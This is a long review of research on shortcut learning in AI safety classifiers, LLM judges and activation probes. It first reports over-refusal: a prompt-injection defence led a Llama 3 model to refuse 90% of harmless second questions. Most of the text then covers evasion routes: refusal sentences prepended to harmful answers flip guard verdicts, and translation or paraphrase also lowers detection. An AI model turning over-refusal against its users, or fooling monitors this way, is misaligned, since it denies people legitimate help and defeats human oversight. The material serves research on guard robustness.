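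A model can also learn to refuse a request because of its position in the prompt. In one experiment, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions. An undefended Llama 3 model refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After fine-tuning with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so the model seems to have learned to refuse whatever comes last. However, an injection also looks like an unrelated task at the end of a prompt, and whether such a task is an injection depends on who wrote it.

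Particular words have a smaller effect than the headline figure of up to 50 points suggests. That figure comes from a separate detector, Lakera Guard, which flagged 9% of ordinary harmless prompts and 59% of a different set containing words common in attacks. Deleting those words from the second set lowered the rate only to 48%, so they accounted for 11 of those 50 points. For another detector, ProtectAI v2, the same deletion reduced false alarms from 54% to 24%. Among the four fine-tuned models, refusals of the prompts with attack words rose by 5 to 12 points in three and fell to zero in the other.

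The study does not compare familiar and unfamiliar topics. It reports that fine-tuning lowered accuracy on exam questions, for instance from 32% to 13% for Llama 3 with StruQ. This shows that fine-tuning damaged the model, but not that the model rejects text because of its topic.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) notes that Li and colleagues joined prompts together artificially. It reports that defended models also fail as agents, sometimes at the first step, before they have read any outside text. Some detectors also wrongly flag the material that agents handle. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), ProtectAI v2 flagged about 1% of harmless web pages and emails, but 30% and 67% of the harmless tool outputs in two agent tests. A detector from Horizon-Labs flagged under 1% of the harmless outputs in both tests, so these false alarms are a avoidable weakness of particular detectors.

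### Guards in other languages

Translation replaces every word of a request but should leave the harm unchanged, so it is a severe paraphrase test. Many guard models do badly on it. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores for WildGuard of 88.8 on English requests, 83.1 on Spanish and 52.8 on Arabic. The errors tend to be harmful requests that the model fails to flag. In *SingGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 had 96% precision but only 58% recall on requests in many languages.

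Low recall alone does not show why a guard fails in this way. The guard could rely on English keywords, it could classify harm well but be unable to process Arabic, or it could detect the harm but score it slightly lower than in English, just below the threshold.

*BanglaShield* (2026) reports that PolyGuard let through 33% of unsafe requests written in Bangla script and 60% of the same requests spelled in Latin letters. The new spelling may have removed cues that PolyGuard relied on, or PolyGuard may have seen too little romanised Bangla to read it. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), models identified the topic of translated texts about as well as in English, but their accuracy on toxicity fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. This is some evidence against a complete failure to read. Judging toxicity takes a finer understanding than naming a topic, though, so poor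 comprehension could still be the problem.

Two studies of chat models' own refusals separate the causes more carefully. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses to harmful requests in ten languages. They modelled the probability that model $j$ responds safely to request $i$ in language $L$ as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

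Here $\theta_j$ is the model's general robustness, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. The request's difficulty in English is $\beta_i$, the general difficulty of the language is $\gamma_L$, and any extra difficulty of that request in that language is $\tau_{iL}$. Finally, $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

Of the 61 combinations of model and sampling settings, 22 failed most often in English, including all those from the Grok and DeepSeek families. The models may have seemed safer in other languages only because they had not understood the request. The researchers checked this for Grok and found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of responses, too few to explain the difference, but the check could detect only misunderstandings that showed in the answer. Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, although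 a few bad translations had large effects (in one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car").

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found the more usual pattern in three small open models. These refused 88% of harmful requests in widely used languages and 44% in languages with little text online, such as Swahili and Khmer. A measure of harmfulness computed from the models' activations still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second group, but harmful requests scored lower. Since the models kept much of the information about harmfulness but did not reliably refuse, their failures often can't be explained by missing a keyword or failing to understand the request.

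*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment on guards. Its 19 guards judged whether an AI agent's next action was safe, given the user's request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the request, leaving the action and the correct label unchanged, and compared the effect with that of English paraphrases and a meaningless change in spacing. Among guards with under 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed 1.5% more verdicts than the spacing change did, and translation into Amharic changed 4.4% more. English paraphrases had less effect than translation on every guard whose verdicts changed at all, which suggests that these guards depend more on the language than on the exact wording.

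The largest models barely changed their verdicts, but stable verdicts do not always show that a model understood the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request, so it was evidently judging the action without using the request.

PolyGuard may recognise plainly harmful Arabic requests by their topic and explicit vocabulary, but lack the finer judgement it has in English. Its F1 score on Arabic requests in *YuFeng-XGuard* is 85.4, close to its 88.9 in English, so it can evidently read Arabic. But when Sabadin and colleagues tested how well it separated implicit hate from harmless lookalikes, its AUC was 0.59 in Arabic and 0.87 in English. Native Arabic speakers scored 0.86 on their measure. This explanation remains a guess, because one test used requests and the other used hateful statements.

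## Refusal wording and tone in judgements of model answers

A user who wants something harmful usually has to name it, but a model's answer can sound responsible and still be harmful. It can open with an apology and a warning, then give the instructions. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that an answer can be polite and free of profanity yet explain an illegal activity in detail. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists other mixed answers that simple rules can't classify, such as soft refusals, partial help, and compliance that opens with a safety warning.

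The label on an answer can also differ from the label on the request, since many answers to malicious requests are safe. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, includes a labelling guide that treats an explanation of why some people believe conspiracy theories about vaccines as harmless, although it refuses nothing, and an insulting reply to an innocent question as harmful. So a classifier that judges answers can go wrong by reacting to how the answer sounds or to the request before it.

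### Refusal sentences added to harmful answers

No refusal in WildGuard's training data is labelled "harmful", so a guard could learn from these data that refusal wording means an answer is safe. Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families for this shortcut. They took the 282 harmful answers in WildGuard's test set and added a refusal sentence to the start of each, without changing anything else in the request or answer. The three refusal sentences they tried were based on the most common refusals in WildGuard's training data. As controls, they used three sentences that are not refusals: one introduces the requested information, one says that the topic involves safety, and one states a fact about geography.

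Their measure is the detection failure rate,

$$\mathrm{DFR} = \frac{1}{|D_H|}\sum_{x \in D_H} \max_{p}\, I_p(x)$$

where $D_H$ is the set of harmful answers, and $I_p(x)$ is 1 if the guard calls answer $x$ harmful as written but harmless once sentence $p$ is added, and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, an answer counts as a failure if any one of the three sentences changes the verdict. The control rate uses the same formula with the three control sentences.

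| Guard | Training data | Recall on unaltered answers (%) | Failure rate, refusal sentences (%) | Failure rate, controls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
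| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The failure rate is a share of all harmful answers, including those the guard missed before they were altered, so it can't exceed the guard's recall. WildGuard flagged only 67% of the unaltered answers, and adding a refusal sentence reversed 56% of those flags.

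In the controls, WildGuard barely reacted to an extra sentence as such or to a mention of safety, which rules out both as explanations for its response to refusal wording. The evidence for a refusal shortcut is much weaker for Qwen3Guard 8B. The remark about safety alone reversed its verdict on 3.9% of the answers, compared with 4.6% for the most effective of the three refusal sentences, so it may just be slightly sensitive to any cautious opening.

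The ranking of the guards mostly fits the idea that training data are responsible. But the guards also differ in size and in the language model they started from, and Llama Guard 3 1B, whose data are undisclosed, did worse than GuardReasoner 8B. A proper test would be to train the same model separately on WildGuardMix and on Aegis2. Size also seems to matter. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard's failure rate was on average six to eight points higher, across two test sets and three positions for the added sentence.

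If the data are responsible, the result for the Aegis2 guards suggests that adding varied safe answers, including some that don't sound like refusals, can make refusal wording less useful as a cue.

The effect varied a lot with the test set and the sentence's position. On the Aegis2 test set, WildGuard's failure rate was 55% with the sentence at the start and 59% with it at the end. Llama Guard 3 1B's failure rate was 8% with it at the start and 39% with it at the end. However, the controls cover only the start, so adding any sentence at the end could produce some of the effect seen there.

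### A shortcut based on meaning

Feng and colleagues also split the refusal sentences into pieces and tested them on WildGuard. A fragment that mentioned fulfilling the request, without declining it, changed no verdicts. A bare statement of inability changed 4.6% of verdicts, and the whole refusal changed 21.4%. In a second series, an apology alone changed 7.1%, and an apology followed by a full refusal changed 37.7%.

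Simple keyword counting doesn't explain this well, because words that had no effect alone had a large effect when they completed a refusal. WildGuard apparently detects that the speaker is declining, which is correct for the added sentence but doesn't show whether the rest of the answer is harmful. A shortcut can therefore depend on a fairly abstract meaning, as in "answers that decline are harmless", as well as on a single word, as in "requests with the word 'bomb' are harmful".

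Exact wording still matters, though. WildGuard's failure rates ranged from 7% to 38% across the six complete refusals tested. The weakest refusal was a plain statement that the model could not give guidance on the topic, which had no more effect than the bare apology. The two strongest combined an apology with a stock phrase. WildGuard probably responds both to the meaning of a refusal and to the phrases it saw most often in training. Llama Guard 3 1B is a better example of responding to meaning, since its failure rate stayed between 16% and 20% for all six.

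The guards may judge a harmful answer harmless because they mistake the whole answer for a refusal. This can be checked for the five guards that also classify whether an answer is a refusal. When an added sentence changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless, it also changed the refusal verdict from "complied" to "refused" in 62% of cases, compared with 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B. Mistaking the answer for a refusal therefore explains part of the effect for WildGuard and a small part for Qwen3Guard.

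### Removing the shortcut from a trained guard

The same team then tried to repair seven of the guards without retraining them, leaving out the two Aegis2 guards because they had so little to repair. The method works on two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, and neurons process the information at each token. The researchers froze the guard's weights and gave each head and neuron a switch. An optimiser then set the switches to meet three goals:

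- With the selected components off, the guard should keep giving its original correct verdicts.
- With only the selected components on, it should reproduce the mistaken verdicts.
- The selected set should be small.

For most guards, they used 300 examples of the shortcut, plus 150 ordinary answers (half of them refusals) to protect normal behaviour. They then permanently disabled the selected components, which were 0.7% to 8.6% of the total.

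After the repair, the average failure rate on WildGuard's test set fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The repair was optimised only on refusal sentences at the start of answers, but the failure rate also fell for sentences in the middle (from 7.7% to 2.3%) and at the end (from 12.2% to 2.8%). This suggests that the same components carry much of the effect wherever the sentence appears. On BeaverTails, a test set which was not used in the repair, the average for opening sentences fell from 17.0% to 4.0%.

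A lower failure rate doesn't always mean that a guard has improved. When the researchers disabled only neurons in WildGuard, failures at the start fell to zero, but recall also fell to 30%. A guard that flags very little gives few correct verdicts that could be reversed. A guard's verdicts can also become harder to reverse because it flags more of everything. This seems to have happened to some extent with Llama Guard 3 1B, whose recall rose from 64% to 77% while its precision, judging from the reported scores, fell from about 70% to 56%.

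Qwen3Guard 8B gives clearer evidence. Its failure rate fell from 6.0% to zero while its recall and precision changed by about a point. At least in that guard, the shortcut could be separated from whatever else the guard uses to detect harm.

The repaired guards could still recognise genuine refusals. Their F1 scores on that task changed by at most 2.1 points, although WildGuard missed 7% of refusals after the repair, up from 2%. Recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of safety therefore seem to depend on partly different components, so a developer can weaken the inference from "refusal" to "harmless" and keep most of the guard's ability to recognise refusals.

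### Scores of paraphrased answers

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether safety classifiers are sensitive to wording in general. They used a small language model to answer prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and to reword each answer several times. The same model filtered out rewordings that it classified as changing the meaning. Six classifiers from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families then scored the original answers and the remaining rewordings from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

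The researchers counted an answer as unstable if at least one paraphrase of it scored on the other side of 0.5. Under 1% of the answers that a guard had confidently classified as safe were unstable, compared with 36% to 75% of those it had confidently classified as unsafe, depending on the guard.

There are two reasons to discount the second range. Rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that very few answers fell into this group for some guards. Counting an answer as unstable when any one paraphrase changes the verdict also inflates the rate. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 10% chance of changing the verdict, about 65% of answers would count as unstable.

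The bigger problem is that the paraphrases may not have kept the original meaning. The researchers checked their filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted, people had rated only 64% as very similar. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but also rejected almost all the good paraphrases. Some of the printed examples clearly differ in meaning. One replaces an instruction to let nobody in with one about preventing "unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3's safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90, which could be reasonable given the change in meaning.

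Other examples do look like errors. Llama Guard 3 gave a score of 0.26 to a statement that people with mental disabilities should be kept apart from society. The score rose to 0.87 when a paraphrase turned this into a formal recommendation, for their own protection and society's benefit. The paraphrase adds a justification but still recommends segregation. Its bureaucratic tone seems to have made the proposal look safe.

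Refusals can also receive inconsistent safety scores. One guard gave 0.98 to a short apology that declined to answer and 0.41 to a refusal that described the conversation as "unsafe", though both are harmless. Feng and colleagues' shortcut would make both look safe, so another cue, perhaps the word "unsafe", seems to have outweighed it in the second refusal.

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. When they used the average score as the target, the guards became more consistent, but partly because their scores shifted towards "safe", and their accuracy on BeaverTails fell slightly. They got better results with a target that leans towards the lower scores when a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest. For Llama Guard 3 8B, this second target reduced the average instability from 45% to 25% and raised accuracy from 72.5% to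 74.5%.

The improvement carried over only partly to styles absent from the fine-tuning, such as legal language and pirate talk. ShieldGemma became more stable on them, but the larger version of Granite Guardian became less stable on answers it had confidently called safe. A more consistent classifier can also still be inaccurate. Fine-tuning roughly halved the average instability of the larger ShieldGemma, but its accuracy on BeaverTails was still only 49%.

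### Apologies and length in comparisons by LLM judges

Researchers often ask an LLM judge which of two answers is safer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges for sensitivity to features unrelated to safety, using 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts as a starting point. In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that had an apology added at the front, and could declare a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy more often than the original by 97 percentage points. The margin was 83 points for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and Command R favoured the original by 49 points.

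This test exaggerates the practical effect, because when two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny preference can decide every comparison. In a second test, closer to normal use, the judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added apologies to all the answers from one of them. This raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 13 with GPT-4o, and by 1 with Command R Plus. An increase of 15 points is far smaller than the 97 in the first test, but it could easily change which model looks safer.

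Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found little sign that judges favour longer answers when assessing safety, although judges are widely believed to favour them in general. They had a model lengthen answers without changing their meaning. In the test against near-identical copies, most judges were neutral or preferred the shorter version, and in the comparison between models, the win rate moved by at most two points. In earlier studies, longer answers often contained more information, so the judges may have been rewarding content. The order of the two answers mattered far more than their length, shifting win rates by up to 29 points.

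Larger judges agreed with human raters more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they were not consistently less sensitive to apologies or to the order of the answers. A human-labelled test can't reveal sensitivity to apologies if the safe answers in it are also the ones that apologise. A panel of three judges whose biases partly cancelled out was steadier than most single judges, though apologies and order still affected it.

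### Newer judges

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that many newer judges have largely lost this weakness. The researchers added fixed sentences before or after 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals. Eight judges, including a simple keyword rule and two guard models, labelled each version separately. The researchers also had most of the judges label identical text again to measure how often a verdict changes by chance.

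The largest effect on a language model came from a refusal placed before a harmful answer. It reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, against 0.5% for chance variation. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figure was 0.4%, and for Qwen-Plus 0.7%. DeepSeek-Chat changed 3.5% of its verdicts, but it disagreed with itself even more often on unaltered text. (These percentages leave out answers that the judge had missed from the start. On the same basis, WildGuard's figure in Feng and colleagues' experiment would be 56%.)

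The guard models also differed. A false claim that the material was for a university course reversed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, and the refusal reversed 8.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more than 1.2%, which is within its chance variation.

Some of the added sentences did more than change the style. The refusal also presented what followed as hypothetical, and the course claim supplied a new context. Such statements could arguably make some texts less harmful. A fake news story is less likely to deceive if it is labelled hypothetical, but working malicious code does the same damage with or without that label. GPT-4o-mini's errors are consistent with this, since the refusal reversed 46% of its verdicts on disinformation and none of its 17 verdicts on malware and hacking. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at sentences that added tone and no new claim, the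 reversal rates fell to 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4.

Two people, one of them an author who labelled every item, checked a sample of 100 reversed verdicts and confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge. In the other ten, the original benchmark had labelled a harmful answer as a refusal.

Some additions to answers made judges more accurate. When a closing lecture warned that the information was dangerous, Llama Guard 4 correctly flagged 16 harmful answers it had missed without the lecture, and it changed no verdicts from harmful to safe. A responsible tone doesn't always make an answer look safer, since a warning can draw attention to the harm.

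The judge's instructions can matter as much as the model. GPT-4o-mini's original instructions were already to judge content and to treat an answer that refuses and then supplies the details as unsafe, yet the refusal reversed 19.9% of its verdicts. With shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content, that fell to 1.7%. The model could evidently find the harm despite the refusal, but didn't reliably base its verdict on it.

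Even a judge that ignores the tone of an answer can be sensitive to the wording of its own instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), Claude Sonnet graded the same models under 12 versions of its instructions. The measured share of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from versions that differed only in phrasing.

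Zhou and colleagues mostly tested cheaper models rather than the strongest available, and the answers being judged came from models two generations old. Their results show that the strong preference for apologies in the 2025 study is not a general property of LLM judges, but they don't show that newer judges are immune to every kind of framing.

### How the request affects the verdict on the answer

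A guard that judges answers usually receives the request too. WildGuard's input format for judging an answer, for example, contains both. The request often supplies context that the guard needs, but the guard may then react to the request instead of the answer.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, isolated this effect by attaching each of 250 safe answers once to a safe request and once to an unsafe one. The unsafe request increased the share of answers labelled unsafe by the following amounts:

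| Guard | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

LLaDA-Guard is the team's own model, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each predict the words of the answer. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate input templates for requests and answers, so the task is less ambiguous. ShieldGemma's low F1 scores elsewhere in the study suggest that some versions rarely flag any answer, which makes its zero less impressive. NemoGuard detects harmful answers well, so its result suggests that a clear template can remove most of the problem.

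The test assumes that an answer stays safe when the request changes, which won't always be true. A test with real exchanges found a smaller effect. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) ran Llama Guard 3 8B on *SEA-SafeguardBench*, their benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures. The guard wrongly flagged 4% of the safe answers when it was given them with a harmful request, and 1% when it was given the answers alone.

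Hiding the request also made the guard miss more harmful answers. The share of harmful requests that the guard recognised as harmful, but whose harmful answers it passed as safe, rose from 16% to 26%. The researchers attribute both changes to shortcut reasoning, in which a harmful request makes the answer look harmful whatever it contains. That may be right, but some of the missed answers could be ones whose harm is hard to recognise without the request. On these figures, showing the request to the guard prevented more errors than it caused.

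The guard did far worse on the opposite combination, a harmful answer to a safe request. It misclassified over 99% of these exchanges, often by calling both parts safe. But the labelling rules probably inflate this figure. A text was labelled "sensitive" when annotators could not agree on it, and the researchers then counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. An exchange in which both parts were sensitive would therefore count as a safe request with a harmful answer.

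Refusal wording may explain the gap between the 4% in this benchmark and the 21-point increase for Llama Guard 3 in Lek and colleagues' test. In real exchanges, a safe answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, and refusal wording makes a guard more likely to label the answer "safe". This could partly hide the request's influence on the guard's judgement, which would be easier to see when a model answers a harmful request with safe advice instead of refusing.

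## Probes that read harm from a model's internal activations

A probe works from a model's activations as it processes text, whereas guard models and LLM judges work from the text itself. Probes once seemed like a way to avoid relying on surface cues, because if a language model forms an internal concept of harm, a probe might detect that concept directly, regardless of the wording.

### How researchers fit a probe

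Most of the probes in this debate are linear and use the activations at the prompt's last token instead of an average over all tokens. Each token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. To train a probe, researchers run labelled prompts through a language model, keeping the model's weights fixed, and fit the probe's weights $w$ to the labels.

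Early probes were almost perfectly accurate, and several research groups took this as evidence that language models represent harmfulness. A linear classifier only adds up weighted numbers, so it is too simple to infer that a question about fertiliser is really about explosives. The argument is that if it can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, the model's activations must already encode the difference.

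Activations also carry a prompt's topic, sentence form and final punctuation, which weakens this argument. If one of these correlates with the label, a linear classifier can use it instead of harmfulness. The training data often don't determine which feature the probe will use. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on at most about 800 prompts, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 activations per token. With more weights than examples, there are usually infinitely many choices of $w$ that separate the training prompts perfectly. Their fitting method, a support vector machine, picks the one that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, but that gap could just as well reflect sentence form as harmfulness.

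### Accuracy on unseen datasets

Wang and colleagues tested probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each probe on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and harmful prompts from one of two other collections. On new prompts from the same sources, accuracy was at least 98.8%. They then tested the probes on three datasets they had not used for training. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

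| Source of harmful training prompts | Familiar data (%) | Dolly, all harmless (%) | HarmBench, all harmful (%) | AdvBench, all harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

Because HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, accuracy on them equals recall. One probe missed every request in HarmBench. Random guessing would have caught half of them, so these probes had learned something that favored the wrong label.

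A likely cause is the difference between questions and commands. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, as does most of BeaverTailsEval, while Alpaca is mostly commands. A probe could separate the first two datasets from Alpaca fairly well by treating questions as harmful and commands as harmless, the reverse of the cue in WildGuard's training data. It would then classify most of AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless, because their requests are commands. These probes also take their activations from the last token, which in a question is typically the question mark.

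Dolly can help check this because it contains many ordinary questions. In six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly than of the harmful ones in HarmBench. That is hard to explain unless the probes were responding to something like the question form. But these probes flagged only 5 to 11% of Dolly, and a pure question detector would have flagged far more. They may have learned a mixed rule, such as "a question about a sensitive topic".

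### Harmless rewrites of harmful prompts

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca or Dolly together with one of four harmful datasets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, which produced near-minimal pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8 to 37% of the rewrites as harmless and flagged the rest as malicious.

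Question form can't explain this result when the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, because both datasets consist mainly of commands. Final punctuation might explain it. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) counted final punctuation marks in copies of the same datasets. Every AdvBench prompt ended with one and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so final punctuation alone separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99. A rewrite that preserves the sentence would normally preserve its final punctuation too. However, none of the HarmBench prompts in that count had final punctuation, and probes trained on HarmBench failed about as badly, so there must be other cues as well.

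The rewrites are not ideal, because the instructions told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" as an example for "launder money". A language model might reasonably process "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder". This probably makes the probes look somewhat worse than they are, although it doesn't explain the result for the bread example.

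Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless rewrites to change their form. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. They take this as confirmation that the probes depended on "instructional patterns", meaning the phrasing and structure of the request. The recovery fits that explanation, but it would also occur if the probes classified anything unfamiliar as harmless, as the probes in the first experiment seemed to do with AdvBench and HarmBench. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to paraphrase the original harmful prompts in the same way. If a probe still flagged those prompts, it would be using more than their form.

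The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of the XSTest questions that are harmless but contain alarming words. This suggests that vocabulary affects the probes too, although the rate depends a good deal on how the probe was made. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) reports false positive rates of 23 to 36% on XSTest for last-token probes trained on other data. Most recent guard models wrongly flag far fewer of these questions than either set of probes.

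### The comparison with word counts

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. These classifiers were 84 to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%, on data similar to their training data. The researchers suggest that probes may therefore rely on similar patterns.

The result shows that the datasets can be separated by their words, but not that the probes rely on those words. Researchers can test this by running the probes on prompts that a word-based rule misclassifies and checking whether the probes misclassify them too.

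In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted probes and a word-frequency classifier, froze both, and tested them on harmful and harmless requests from an outside source. The word-frequency classifier's AUROC was 0.607, not far above chance (0.5), while the probes scored 0.873 to 0.886. Much of what the probes had learned was therefore not vocabulary. Sentence form or topic could still account for some of the difference, since a word-frequency classifier captures those only crudely.

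The same team had earlier found that some prompts in its data carried item numbers that correlated with the labels, and that the same underlying requests appeared in both the training and test sets. The researchers fixed both flaws before running the newer probes. A probe can exploit such flaws unnoticed, because its accuracy score doesn't show which cues it used.

### When a ranking turns upside down

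*The Illusion of Intent* calls linear probes "sophisticated keyword counters". It reports that their AUROC in several language models fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the experimenters removed the most predictive words from the prompts.

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. At an AUROC of 0.10, the harmless prompt gets the higher score 90% of the time, so flipping the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.90. For this reason, Llorente-Saguer reports an "effective AUROC", the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, for some methods whose scores have no natural direction.

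An AUROC below 0.10 means that the activations still held information about which prompts were harmful, but the probe ranked the two groups in the wrong order. If the activations had held no such information, the score would have been near 0.5.

Such a reversal can arise if harmful training prompts contain weapon words and a lot of technical detail, while some harmless prompts contain technical detail alone. A probe might learn a large positive weight for weapon words and a small negative one for technical detail, which helps it avoid flagging the harmless technical prompts. Deleting the weapon words leaves only the negative weight in effect, so the harmful prompts, which have the most technical detail, score lowest. The deletion can also introduce other differences between the two groups, because harmful prompts probably lose more words and may end up shorter or less grammatical.

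The collapse is good evidence that the probes depended heavily on the deleted words, but weaker evidence that they ignored meaning, because those words carry much of the meaning. Few people could tell whether a request was harmful from "how do I build a" alone. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports a similar result for probes that detect sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Their AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points when text that gave the behaviour away was filtered out. This result is also hard to interpret, because even a good detector should do somewhat worse after losing part of its evidence.

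### Training on matched pairs

Deleting words damages a prompt, so *The Illusion of Intent* adds a test that uses pairs of intact prompts, one harmful and one harmless, which share their vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes did badly on this test too. The paper proposes training probes on such pairs, a method it calls Contrastive Intent Probing. Words that appear in both prompts can't distinguish them, so the probe has to learn some other difference. The paper reports a substantial improvement on same-vocabulary pairs, but describes the experiment as a preliminary pilot.

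Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, use a simpler form of pairing. They match harmful and harmless requests by topic and compute the average difference in activations,

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{harmful}} - h_i^{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

If both members of a pair are about computer networks, whatever the activations encode about networks should largely cancel. This happens because each topic appears equally often among the harmful and harmless examples. It doesn't depend on subtracting within pairs, since the formula gives exactly the same $w$ as subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. Pairing removes only what the two members of a pair have in common. If every harmful member is a command and every harmless one a question, the difference between commands and questions remains in $w$.

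The clearest figures come from a related problem, detecting prompt injections. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes probes trained with two kinds of harmless example. A "clean twin" matches a conversation containing an attack but leaves out the attack, and a "look-alike" is harmless text that resembles an attack. In applications seen in training, the new probe flagged a median of 17% of the twins and 11% of the look-alikes, compared with 80% and 98% for a standard probe. The new probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks.

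The new probe also used a different classifier, but that classifier still flagged most twins and look-alikes when trained on the standard data, so the reduction in false alarms came from the new data. Each kind of example mainly reduced false alarms on its own kind. Adding only twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding only look-alikes left many twins flagged. The pattern held in applications the probe had not seen, although adding look-alikes reduced detection somewhat there. A probe trained on pairs evidently learns to ignore the cues those pairs control for, but may still rely on others.

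Developers of production probes use similar examples. Kramár and colleagues included conversations about computer security that develop like a gradual attack but never turn malicious.

But training on harmless examples is not always enough. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for weapons-related conversations still reacted to isolated technical terms, even though earlier developers had included plenty of harmless biology in the training data. They attribute this to how the probes combine scores. A probe scores every token and averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, and training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring windows. A few high-scoring tokens can therefore determine how a long conversation is classified.

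He and colleagues instead averaged the eight highest windows and, for harmless conversations, penalised scores that varied a lot within a conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall rose by about 36% compared with strong earlier probes. Averaging eight windows is less strict than it sounds because the windows overlap. A single extreme token falls in 16 of them, so all eight of the top windows could contain it.

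### Training on broader data

Another reply to Wang and colleagues is that their probes' training set was too narrow. A person who had seen only harmful questions and harmless commands might also draw the wrong conclusion about what makes a request harmful.

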